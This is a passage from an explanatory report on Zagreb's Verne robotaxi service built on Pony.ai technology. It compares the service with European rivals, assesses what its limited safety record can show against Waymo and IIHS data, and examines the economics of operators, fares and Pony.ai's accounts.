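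Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary minicabs. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the licensed driver must therefore stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. A Bloomberg reporter who took a ride that week saw the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel. Verne's paid rides probably have a similar legal basis.

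Since 15 May 2026, Britain has also had a separate permit scheme that allows trials with nobody at the wheel. By 4 September, no company had completed even the first stage of the process in London. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told the Associated Press it was not clear how long approval would take.

Waymo, Alphabet's American robotaxi company, had a more ambitious plan for London. It aimed to offer a fully driverless service there in the fourth quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported. On 14 April, six days after the Zagreb launch, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had started driving themselves in London with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its staff had previously driven tens of thousands of miles in the city manually. In early September, the Associated Press still listed Waymo and China's Baidu among the companies preparing to carry passengers in London.

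Zagreb, a city of fewer than a million people, surprisingly opened before London. The Next Web partly credits Verne's years of talks with local authorities and its connection to Rimac, one of Croatia's best-known technology companies. But neither city needed its new driverless law to start paid rides with someone behind the wheel, so the timing may have depended more on when each company had its cars ready.

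### Switzerland

The closest Swiss equivalent of Zagreb's paid service is in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich. It opened to the public on 28 September 2026, after a year of testing, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Arrivano i robotaxi anche in Svizzera* (2026). Three electric cars run between about 100 fixed stops in four municipalities. Passengers book in an app called Iamo, and a safety driver sits behind the wheel.

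Le News' *Switzerland's first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026) gives the fare as CHF 4.70 plus CHF 0.38 per kilometre, so a ten-kilometre ride costs CHF 8.50, more than four times Zagreb's introductory fare of €1.99. The Swiss organisers call their service a pilot, while Verne and its partners call theirs commercial. "Commercial" clearly means only that passengers pay, since a flat €1.99 to the airport is far too little to cover the operator's wages.

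*Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten* (Rychlewska, 2026) reports that passengers booked the Furttal cars around 100 times in the first month. Zagreb averaged about 800 rides a month up to mid-October, but with more cars and longer hours. The Furttal cars run only from 13:00 to 17:00, and each was booked on average roughly once every three and a half hours of service. If ten cars in Zagreb were on duty for all 14 hours of the launch timetable, each would have averaged one ride about every five hours.

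PostBus, the Swiss public bus company, is testing shared taxis with Baidu's Apollo Go in the cantons of St. Gallen and Appenzell. The tests began on 1 June 2026 in a rural area of 80 square kilometres with poor public transport. Drivers are on board but may take their hands off the wheel. By 12 June the Federal Roads Office had given permission for the service to run without drivers, according to La Télé's *CarPostal autorisée à lancer des taxis autonomes en Suisse orientale* (2026). PostBus had this permission three months before the first driverless passenger rides in Zagreb, but it doesn't plan to start its regular service, with 25 cars, until 2027.

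WeRide and Uber announced in June that they would bring robotaxis to Zurich too. According to Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026), they planned to start later in 2026, once regulators had cleared the service, making Zurich their second European city after Madrid. Zurich would also become the first Swiss region with on-demand self-driving taxis, according to Swissinfo's *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich* (2026). The canton of Zurich did become the first, but with the Furttal cars rather than Uber and WeRide's.

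In early August, WeRide planned robotaxi services in six EU markets but had none running in the EU, according to Dobler (2026) in *Bringt WeRide 2027 den ersten Robotaxi nach Dänemark?* Denmark was due to follow in 2027.

### The services side by side

The table lists services in the order they first carried passengers, with planned services last. The information on London is from early September 2026.

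| Service | Vehicle | Passengers since | Who can ride, and at what price | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffhausen, line 13 | Converted van | 2023 (trial ended February 2025) | Public transport passengers; fare unclear | Safety driver |
| Barcelona, Renault and WeRide | Bus | March 2025 (test) | Anyone, free | Unclear |
| Zagreb, paid service | Car | 8 April 2026 | Customers with the app; €1.99 at launch | Safety operator |
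| Zurich Airport, WeRide | Shuttle bus | Early September 2026 without a driver | Only on the airport's premises | None |
| London, Uber and Wayve | Car | 3 September 2026 | Uber customers, who pay | Licensed driver |
| Zagreb, driverless test rides | Car | 10 September 2026 | Invited guests, not on sale | None |
| Furttal, Iamo | Car | 28 September 2026 | Customers with the app; CHF 4.70 plus CHF 0.38 per km | Safety driver |
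| Zurich, Uber and WeRide | Car | Planned for late 2026 | Uber customers | Unclear |
| London, Waymo | Car | Planned for late 2026 | Not open in early September | None planned |
| Eastern Switzerland, PostBus and Baidu | Car | Planned for 2027 | Not open yet | None planned |

### Which versions hold?

A self-driving vehicle carried passengers in Schaffhausen more than three years before the Zagreb service, so Zagreb's was not the first to do so. Nor was Zagreb the first to let the public on board, since line 13 was part of public transport.

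The April claim is much stronger. None of the other cars in the table carried paying passengers before 8 April 2026. Verne's service was arguably barely public at first, because most people who wanted a ride were still on the waiting list. But even counting only from 19 August, when Uber began offering the cars to its own customers, Zagreb was 15 days ahead of London and 40 days ahead of the Furttal.

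MOIA, the Volkswagen subsidiary with self-driving projects in Hamburg and Oslo, is the competitor most likely to have launched before Zagreb's service. If it charged members of the public for self-driving rides in either city before 8 April, Zagreb's service was not Europe's first.

A more basic objection is that a taxi with a person at the wheel isn't really a robotaxi. *Robotaxis* (2026), which the University of St. Gallen's mobility institute (IMO) published with Mobileye, Verne's original choice of supplier, said it was still hardly possible to use a self-driving car on public roads in Europe. It came out in May, a month after the Zagreb launch. Requiring an empty driver's seat would exclude Zagreb's paid service, along with those in London and the Furttal. The April claim to be Europe's first would then be false, but none of these rivals could make it either.

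The September claim is narrower and probably holds for cars. No other car in the table had carried passengers without staff on board by 10 September. The companies were open about the rides being tests, and Alvarez reported that they take place under Croatia's rules for testing prototypes. Popa claimed more broadly that these were the first fully driverless passenger rides anywhere in Europe. That would include buses, so a single shuttle carrying passengers without staff on a public road before September would disprove it. Valence in France, where Renault and WeRide already had a test project in March 2025, is an obvious place to look for one.

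Zagreb does not yet meet the strictest version of the claim, because customers there cannot buy a driverless ride. Customers could not buy one in London in early September either, or in the Furttal when its service opened. Verne told Mrazović that it aims to open driverless rides to everyone in 2027, the same year as PostBus. Waymo planned to offer them in London before then, so Zagreb could be the first to charge for robotaxi rides but not the first to sell them without an operator.

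### If buses count, or Russia

People who leave out buses usually do so because a bus follows a fixed line, while a taxi goes where the passenger wants. Zagreb's paid service is a taxi by that standard, since customers choose where they are picked up and dropped off. The driverless test rides all follow one route, so in that respect they are more like Schaffhausen's line 13 than a taxi.

Size doesn't clearly distinguish the Schaffhausen van from a robotaxi either, since the van belongs to class M1, the legal category for ordinary cars and other passenger vehicles with up to eight seats besides the driver's. If the van counts as a robotaxi, Zagreb was not the first to offer self-driving rides to the public. Zagreb may also not have been the first to charge for them, since passengers on a public transport line normally need a ticket.

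Russia could change the answer for cars as well. Moscow is in Europe by the usual geographical definition, and the Russian technology company Yandex has self-driving taxis there. If Yandex sold rides to the public before April 2026, the April claim is false for Europe as a whole. The September claim is also false if, before 10 September, Yandex carried passengers with nobody from the company in the car. The companies did not define "Europe" in either announcement.

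"The EU's first commercial robotaxi service" would have been a safer claim, because an earlier service in Moscow, London, Oslo or anywhere in Switzerland would not disprove it.

### Ten cars against thousands

People in China and the United States can already buy the kind of ride that Verne is still preparing to offer in Zagreb. Le News reported that Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go have both carried millions of passengers, in some cases on motorways. Verne had counted just over 5,000 rides by mid-October, and its driverless cars avoid Zagreb's bypass.

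The Zagreb fleet is small compared with the one Pony.ai plans worldwide. By its own account, Pony.ai was running paid driverless services in four large Chinese cities in September and aiming for more than 3,500 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2026, up from the 3,000 it had planned in April. If it meets that target, the ten or so cars that reporters counted in Zagreb in the spring would make up about 0.3% of the fleet, and the 30 that Verne wants in 2027 less than 1%.

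Zagreb's distance is a smaller fraction of Pony.ai's worldwide total for driverless rides than for rides with an operator. By 10 September, the Zagreb fleet had covered just over 200,000 kilometres, or 0.2% of the 100 million that Pony.ai's vehicles had driven autonomously worldwide. More than 40 million of Pony.ai's kilometres were fully driverless. If 500 guests in Zagreb each rode the full 22-kilometre route alone, they would add 11,000 driverless kilometres, less than 0.03% of Pony.ai's driverless total.

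In April, Waymo cited data from an even larger total of 170 million driverless miles (about 274 million kilometres) in the United States. At its pace from April to September, the Zagreb fleet would need around 570 years to cover that distance, and it has driven nearly all of its kilometres so far with an operator on board.

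## How safe is it, and how much can the record so far show?

The Zagreb robotaxis have not driven far enough for anyone to tell whether they are safer than cars with human drivers, and Verne and Pony.ai have published little about what goes wrong. The best evidence that driverless cars can be safe comes from Waymo in the United States, which uses a different system on different roads.

### What is public about Zagreb

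In early May, Verne's Filip Cindrić told AFP that there had been no reported collisions over "tens of thousands of kilometres", according to The Star. The fleet had passed 200,000 kilometres by 10 September and 5,000 rides by mid-October. Mrazović, who reported the number of rides, gave no figures for crashes or takeovers.

Butinović and Matanović (2026) reported on 22 November, in *FOTO Rimčev robotaksi sudjelovao u prometnoj nesreći, imamo reakciju iz Vernea*, that a Verne robotaxi had been in a collision at a junction. The people involved moved the vehicles off the road, and the police and Verne were gathering information about the cause. The newspaper's tags for the story include overtaking and two streets that meet east of the city centre, Avenija Marina Držića and Ulica kneza Branimira. That junction is well away from the route between Buzin and the airport, so an operator was probably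 on board. It is unclear whether anybody was hurt, who was at fault, or whether an operator had taken over.

A video of an incident between a robotaxi and another car also started an argument about fault. In Večernji list's *Prometni stručnjak analizirao incident s robotaksijem*, the traffic expert Marušić objects to automatically treating the video as an example of a robotaxi's mistake. Marušić wants someone to establish whether the robotaxi broke a traffic rule and to examine the other driver's actions, which the headline calls deliberate. The video may show the November collision or a separate event.

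Verne has published passenger ratings but not the number of complaints. The ratings measure comfort and novelty more than safety, because a passenger looking at a phone may not notice a near miss with a cyclist.

To compare the service with human drivers, outsiders would need to know how far the cars have driven with and without an operator, how often and why operators took over, and what happened in every collision, however minor. So far only the total distance is public.

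### Does anyone have to publish the figures?

Croatia's rules on driverless cars seem to require companies to keep safety data and give it to the authorities, but not to publish it. The government's first draft, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa na cestama* (2024), lets the interior ministry and other supervisory bodies demand driving data from the owner or manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to investigate accidents, offences and technical faults. An owner that refuses faces a fine of €10,000 to €50,000. The draft does not give the public access to the data or require the company to report crash totals regularly.

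If the paid rides are legally ordinary taxi rides, as seems likely, these duties may not cover them. Verne could then lawfully leave every operator takeover unreported. A manufacturer with EU approval for a driverless system must also report safety problems to the authorities, but it is not public whether the Zagreb cars have that approval.

American rules are much more open. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. According to Waymo, the requirement covers any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. NHTSA publishes the reports, so researchers can check a company's count against them.

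The American system collects crash reports but not the distance driven, which is a large gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied crash reports from several companies. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. They also had to read and classify the written description of each crash, which will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS concluded that federal monitoring could not keep up with a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

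Zagreb has the opposite gap, with a distance but no crash reports.

### What 5,000 rides can prove

If a fleet has driven some distance without an injury crash, dividing three by that distance gives an upper limit on its true injury crash rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a fleet that averaged three injury crashes over that distance would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none.

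The average ride length in Zagreb is not public. At an assumed 8 kilometres per ride, 5,000 rides would total 40,000 kilometres. If nobody was hurt over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as 75 injury crashes per million kilometres.

Waymo estimates that human drivers in the American cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 2.3 per million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet with human drivers would have a 91% chance of covering 40,000 kilometres without an injury crash. Ordinary taxi drivers would therefore also be expected to complete 5,000 rides without one.

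The 200,000 kilometres the fleet had driven by September are a better basis for the estimate, because they presumably also include test drives and empty trips. If there was no injury crash over that distance, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would fall to 15 per million kilometres, still more than six times the rate for human drivers in the United States.

The table applies the same rule to longer and shorter distances. The last column shows how long the 30 cars Verne wants in 2027 would take to cover each distance at 200 kilometres a day each. The first row is the distance for 500 driverless guest rides.

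| Distance without an injury crash | Upper limit per million km | Time for 30 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 km | 273 | 2 days |
| 40,000 km | 75 | 1 week |
| 200,000 km | 15 | 33 days |
| 1.3 million km | 2.3 (the American human rate) | 7 months |
| 3 million km | 1 | 500 days |

A single injury crash would raise the distance needed to show a rate below one per million kilometres, the last row, to about 4.7 million kilometres, or 790 days. Even a very good system could easily have one such crash. At Waymo's rate of about 0.4 per million kilometres, a fleet would have only a 29% chance of driving 3 million kilometres without an injury crash.

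Deaths would take far longer to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as up to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Verne's 30 cars would have to drive for more than 150 years without a fatal crash to show that their rate was lower.

The November collision adds little information about the fleet's safety. If the fleet kept up its earlier pace, it had driven about 300,000 kilometres by then. One collision in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 19 per million kilometres. IIHS's figures imply that human drivers in four American cities have around 2.5 crashes per million kilometres that are serious enough for a police report. At that rate, human drivers would have had a roughly even chance of at least one such crash over the same distance. The Zagreb fleet may also have had minor collisions that no newspaper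 reported.

### Why the operator makes the record hard to read

Nearly all the kilometres driven in Zagreb were in cars with an operator at the wheel, so the safety record reflects the system and a trained human together. When an operator prevents a crash by braking for a cyclist the system has not detected, the system's failure does not appear in the crash count.

Suppose the operators took control once every 1,000 kilometres, and one takeover in 20 prevented a collision. Over 200,000 kilometres, they would have taken control 200 times. The record would show no crashes, even though the same cars would have had ten without operators. These numbers are invented, but neither Verne nor Pony.ai has published anything that rules them out.

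Some operators take over early out of caution, or because another driver is behaving oddly, so a takeover does not always mean the system was about to crash. Companies often replay a takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulator is realistic enough, this can distinguish takeovers that prevented a collision from those that did not. If Verne and Pony.ai have done this for Zagreb, the results would be more useful for judging safety than the number of rides.

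Operators can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's operator was watching a video on a phone. People find it hard to watch a system that almost never needs them, so operators become less reliable as the system improves.

Of Waymo's 89 crashes that met the threshold for a police report, 64 happened without a driver. IIHS used only those 64 to calculate the driverless crash rate.

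### The evidence from Waymo

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers have compared parts of this record with human driving.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues, which used the crash reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

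The second study, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

Other researchers, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, looked at insurance claims instead. Claims don't depend on which crashes reach the police, because people who want compensation have a reason to come forward. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, claims for property damage were 88% lower and claims for injuries 92% lower than for human drivers. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

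The IIHS study of July 2026 is especially useful because Waymo did not carry it out. The IIHS analysed 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In that time, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver, and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met the threshold for a police report and 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers did. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

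Waymo's latest figures cover the longest distance. The table converts them to kilometres.

| Type of crash, per million km | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.42 | 2.34 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.18 | 1.00 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | below 0.01 | 0.13 | −95% |

These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In total, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have been in more than 1,000. For injury crashes involving pedestrians, the numbers were 7 and 93.

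The studies differ in how they count and whom they compare, but all find a large reduction. Only a very large error in the data would turn Waymo's result into a disadvantage.

### Objections to the Waymo figures

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers, and even IIHS relied on crash reports that Waymo wrote. A company could make a collision sound harmless in its report. Waymo replies that NHTSA requires these reports and can investigate gaps in them. For the most serious crashes, Waymo also requests the police report to check how badly people were hurt. The insurance study is another check, because an injured person can file a claim regardless of what the company wrote.

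Critics also question the human figures, because many human drivers don't report their crashes, while Waymo's sensors detect even a light touch. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes don't reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. If every injury crash had been reported, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

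Waymo's measured safety can depend heavily on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower than human drivers', while Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods, and the IIHS figure also includes crashes without injuries. In Phoenix, IIHS found a 76% reduction. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller reduction may come from inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If many minor crashes between human drivers there go unrecorded, the human rate is too low and Waymo looks worse than it is. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

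Comparisons with national averages can also mislead. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for the whole United States, while Waymo's rate in the IIHS study was about 1.3, or about 40% lower. This understates the difference because the national figure counts a collision between two cars once, while IIHS counts each car involved. The national figure also includes long drives on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile than in cities.

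Streetsblog USA argues that human driving is far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and a passenger choosing a taxi would reasonably compare the robotaxi with a sober professional driver. The comparison with newer cars only partly answers this objection, because those cars have ordinary drivers too. The average still matters for a city as a whole, because robotaxis would replace some trips by both bad and good drivers.

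Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo has had easier roads because its cars stick to urban ones it has already mapped. Waymo therefore leaves motorways out of the figures for human drivers and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison much fairer, but we still can't tell from it how the cars would do on roads Waymo has chosen not to use.

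Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit vehicles without contact. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash does not count against the robotaxi. Human drivers cause such crashes too, so the omission does not necessarily favour Waymo, but nobody can tell from these figures whether robotaxis cause more of them.

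### Pony.ai's record

For Zagreb, Pony.ai's own record should matter more than Waymo's. Pony.ai's cars have driven 40 million kilometres without a driver, nearly all in China. Over that distance, there would be about 94 injury crashes at the rate for human drivers in America and about 17 at Waymo's rate. Pony.ai therefore almost certainly has enough data to show which of these rates its own is closer to.

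Pony.ai does not appear to have published such a comparison, and Chinese authorities, unlike NHTSA, do not publish individual crash reports. The distance driven shows that Pony.ai can keep a driverless service going and that the authorities have let it continue, but not how many people were hurt.

In May 2025 a Pony.ai robotaxi with no passengers caught fire on a street in Beijing, and nobody was injured. A fire is dangerous even if the software drives perfectly, and a statistic that covers only collisions would not include it.

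The best-documented crash happened in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car without a driver hit a central reservation and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt. A diagnostic check had wrongly found a mismatch in the car's position and shut down the driving system while the car was moving. California suspended the company's permit for driverless tests, and in 2022 Pony.ai recalled the software in three cars. In May 2022 the state also revoked Pony.ai's permit for tests with safety drivers, because the company had not properly monitored those drivers' driving records.

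The Fremont crash happened three and a half years before the launch of the seventh-generation system used in Zagreb, so it is weak evidence about today's cars. Pony.ai has since described backup modes that should bring the car to a safe stop after a fault. The crash is still a good reason to ask for test results on those modes, because it happened after a safety check failed.

### How far the results carry over to Zagreb

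Waymo's results show that driverless cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in a large city. They also suggest that a system can stay about as safe when it moves to a new area. Across Waymo's five areas, its injury rate ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If Pony.ai's system is equally consistent and has a good record in China, that record need not worsen in Zagreb. Such consistency is plausible, but a good record in China is not publicly documented.

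One company's good safety record does not show that another company is safe. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Both companies had Level 4 systems and dealt with the same hills, fog and trams, but their software and handling of safety differed.

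Trams alone probably don't justify rejecting the American evidence, since Waymo has a good record in San Francisco, where trams run in ordinary traffic. Pony.ai would still have to show that its system can cope with Zagreb's trams, because its training data doesn't include Waymo's experience.

Local driving habits may matter more. Verne's Marko Pejković told Vitas in October that Pony.ai's system had been fully adapted from Chinese traffic to Zagreb's. That is hard for outsiders to judge without figures from before and after.

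Rear-end crashes are a good place to look for problems. In Waymo's data, they had the smallest reduction in injuries, at 48%, and made up about half of its injury crashes. Since Waymo's cars rarely run into anyone, the usual danger is a driver who follows too closely and doesn't expect the robotaxi to brake. Verne's own video shows its Zagreb cars braking needlessly at least once. Drivers in Zagreb may follow more closely than those in Phoenix, and on the airport road the cars travel at up to 80 km/h, where a rear-end crash would do more damage than on a city street.

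Zagreb also gets more snow than any of Waymo's five areas, so data from those areas can't show much about how a robotaxi brakes on a snowy tram track.

Insurers face the same problem when they price liability cover for a fleet in a new city, which is the subject of *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. In credibility weighting, a standard insurance method, the insurer combines the fleet's own record with evidence from elsewhere and gives the fleet's record more weight as it grows. Suppose an insurer decided to weigh the two equally once the Zagreb fleet had driven 3 million kilometres. After the first 200,000 kilometres, the fleet's own record would count for about 6% of the estimate, and the rest would have to come from outside Zagreb, ideally from Pony.ai's driverless cars in China.

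## Can it make money and spread, and what would that mean for taxi drivers?

The paid rides in Zagreb almost certainly lose money, and that is unlikely to change while an employee sits in every car. Without that employee, a robotaxi could plausibly cover its costs, but it would need about three times as many customers as it has now and a fare closer to a normal taxi's. With around ten cars, the service is too small to have much effect on the city's taxi drivers.

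### What the paid rides bring in

Verne provided 5,000 rides in the 188 days to 13 October, or about 27 a day. If ten cars shared them, each car averaged fewer than three rides a day.

At €1.99 a ride, the fleet took in about €53 a day. If that price includes Croatia's 25% VAT, as consumer prices normally do, about €42 was left after tax. Uber's customers may have paid more since August, which would raise these figures, and neither app's current price is clear. But even if the last 1,500 rides had cost €10 each, the fleet would have averaged less than €120 a day.

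The latest figures don't show clear growth either. Pony.ai reported more than 200,000 kilometres on 10 September. Its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give the same figure up to 31 October, along with "several thousand" rides. At the earlier pace, the cars would have reached about 265,000 kilometres by then. They may have driven less in the autumn, or Pony.ai may have reused the old number.

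Most of that driving earned no money. If the average ride was 10 kilometres long, customers were on board for 50,000 of the 200,000 kilometres. The rest would be tests and trips to pick people up or return to base.

Verne probably never aimed to make a profit in the service's first year. Claims Journal reported in May that the company was counting on Zagreb's difficult streets to provide valuable data. The low fare helps by attracting passengers who want to go to places a test driver might not choose.

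### What changes without the operator

Verne's costs are not public, so the table below uses assumed ones. The assumptions are that a car is on duty 14 hours a day, as at the launch, that an employee costs €12 an hour including the employer's contributions, and that everything else, such as the car, charging, cleaning, insurance and parking, adds €60 a day. The last two columns show how many rides a car would need each day to cover these costs after VAT.

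| Staff | Staff cost per car per day | Total cost per car per day | Rides needed at €1.99 | Rides needed at €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in every car | €168 | €228 | 144 | 29 |
| One remote employee for 10 cars | €17 | €77 | 49 | 10 |
| One remote employee for 30 cars | €6 | €66 | 42 | 9 |

With an operator, the introductory fare can't work, since it would take 144 rides in 14 hours, or one every six minutes. A €10 fare would take 29 rides a day, or one every 29 minutes. That is more rides than Pony.ai's cars complete in the Chinese cities where the company reports its best results.

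Without the operator, a car would need nine or ten rides a day at €10 each to cover its costs. Verne's cars now carry fewer than three customers a day at €1.99 each, so removing the operator would solve only part of the problem. At the current price, even a car without an operator would need a customer every 20 minutes.

Most of the saving comes from going from one employee per car to one for every ten cars, which saves €151 per car per day. Going from ten cars per employee to thirty saves only another €11. If Verne had to keep one remote employee for every driverless car, as it may well do during the tests, it would save nothing on wages.

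The table leaves out whatever Verne pays Uber and Pony.ai. If the two together took 40% of the fare after VAT, a driverless car charging €10 a ride would need 14 rides a day instead of nine.

On the same assumptions, ten cars with operators cost €2,280 a day, or about €84 for each of the 27 rides. Verne would lose around €800,000 a year. The loss per ride is very high, but the yearly total is small for a company that has raised more than €150 million from private investors and probably spends far more on its engineers.

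### Pony.ai's break-even in China

Pony.ai has reported that its seventh-generation cars, the same generation as in Zagreb, cover their costs in two Chinese cities, the first of which was Guangzhou. In the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), finance chief Leo Wang said net revenue there (fares after discounts and refunds) averaged 299 yuan per car per day, from 23 orders.

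That is about €36 a day, or roughly €1.60 a ride. The fare in Guangzhou is therefore lower than Zagreb's introductory fare of €1.99, which many reports treated as a giveaway. After VAT, the Zagreb fare leaves almost exactly the same amount per ride. A Guangzhou car earns more because it carries 23 customers a day, compared with three for a Zagreb car.

The result for Shenzhen came a few months later. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* gives an average of 338 yuan a day for February 2026, again from 23 orders. It lists the costs that the company counts:

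- depreciation of the car and of the driving equipment
- charging, maintenance and insurance
- remote operations and other labour
- parking and network infrastructure.

This is a fairly complete list of what it costs to keep a car on the road. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) noted in *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) that it omits research at head office and the cost of starting in new cities and countries. Both are large in Zagreb, where the companies spent months mapping, testing and adapting the system before they sold a ride. The list also contains no licence fee for the driving system, because Pony.ai doesn't have to pay itself, though Verne presumably has to pay one.

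The Guangzhou claim is based on averages for only the two weeks to 23 November 2025, just after the new cars entered service, according to a footnote in *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025). The number of newly registered users had nearly doubled within a week of the launch, so some of the 23 daily orders probably came from people who were curious.

Shenzhen's full month is better evidence, although February included the Chinese New Year holiday, when orders rose to 26 a day. From early 2025 to November 2025, Pony.ai's cars across China averaged 15 rides a day. At Guangzhou's fare, 15 rides would bring in about 195 yuan, a third less than the company reported it needed to break even.

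### Why the costs fell, and which savings Zagreb shares

Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its self-driving equipment by 70% from the sixth generation to the seventh, and expected to cut it by another 20% for cars built in 2026. Together, the two cuts would lower the cost by 76%. Verne should benefit when it buys more cars, depending on how much of the saving Pony.ai passes on.

Insurance for Pony.ai's cars in China has also become cheaper. According to the company's results for the third quarter of 2026, the premium per seventh-generation car fell 19% at the latest renewal and is now about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers have a financial reason to judge risk accurately, so the lower premiums are some evidence of safety that doesn't come from Pony.ai's engineers. A Croatian insurer would still have to decide how much of that evidence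 applies to Zagreb.

Savings on staff depend on fleet size. In November 2025, Pony.ai expected to reach one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of the year. Croatian law seems to require remote operators to work in Croatia, so Verne can't share Pony.ai's staff in China. With 30 cars in 2027, Verne would need only one remote employee per shift at that ratio, but it would probably want at least two, in case a passenger calls while one is busy with a stuck car.

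Pony.ai spreads other costs over more vehicles too. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* describes a self-driving delivery truck that will use the same charging, service centres, ground support and remote assistance as the robotaxis. In Zagreb, the revenue from about ten cars has to cover the cost of the whole base.

A larger fleet also attracts more customers per car, at least up to a point. With more cars on the road, the nearest one is usually closer, so people wait less and order more often. James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, called the cars "moving billboards" because many new users download the app after seeing one. With ten cars in a zone of 90 square kilometres, people in Zagreb rarely see one, and many customers are a long way from the nearest free car. That distance may explain part of the low number of rides.

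The Chinese results show that a robotaxi can cover its running costs at a very low fare, for a time, in a dense city with a large fleet. Zagreb has well under a tenth of Guangzhou's population, but taxi fares are higher in Europe, and Pony.ai said in November that it was focusing on markets with high fares. At €10 a ride, Verne would need far fewer than 23 customers a day.

### What Pony.ai's accounts show

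Pony.ai as a whole still loses a great deal of money. The table shows its results for July to September 2026.

| Item | Million US dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue from robotaxis | 17.8 |
| Revenue from self-driving trucks | 18.0 |
| Other revenue | 8.9 |
| Cost of providing these products and services | −36.7 |
| Research, sales and administration | −76.6 |
| Operating loss | −68.7 |
| Net loss | −136.3 |

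Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose 165% from a year earlier, and passenger fares rose nearly 400%. The robotaxi figure also includes revenue from cars delivered to partners, and the company didn't publish the two amounts separately, as 凤凰网财经 (Phoenix Finance) pointed out in *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't divide the fares by the number of cars to check whether the break-even has lasted.

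Pony.ai's net loss more than doubled from the previous year, but the increase had little to do with robotaxis. The company lost $77 million on paper because securities it owned fell in value. Its operating loss, which excludes that, was slightly smaller than a year earlier.

A car that only breaks even contributes nothing towards research or head office costs. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and wants 3,500 by the end of 2026. With 3,500, each car would have to earn about $215 a day more than it costs to run to cover the company's operating loss of $68.7 million a quarter. That is five times the daily revenue of a car in Guangzhou. If each car made a profit of $10 a day, the company would need about 75,000 cars to cover the same loss.

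Pony.ai had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets and used $78 million in the quarter, so its money would last more than three years at that rate. Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) reported that it had $1.5 billion in cash at the end of 2025. But by mid-November its shares had lost about three quarters of their value since the start of the year, which would make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares.

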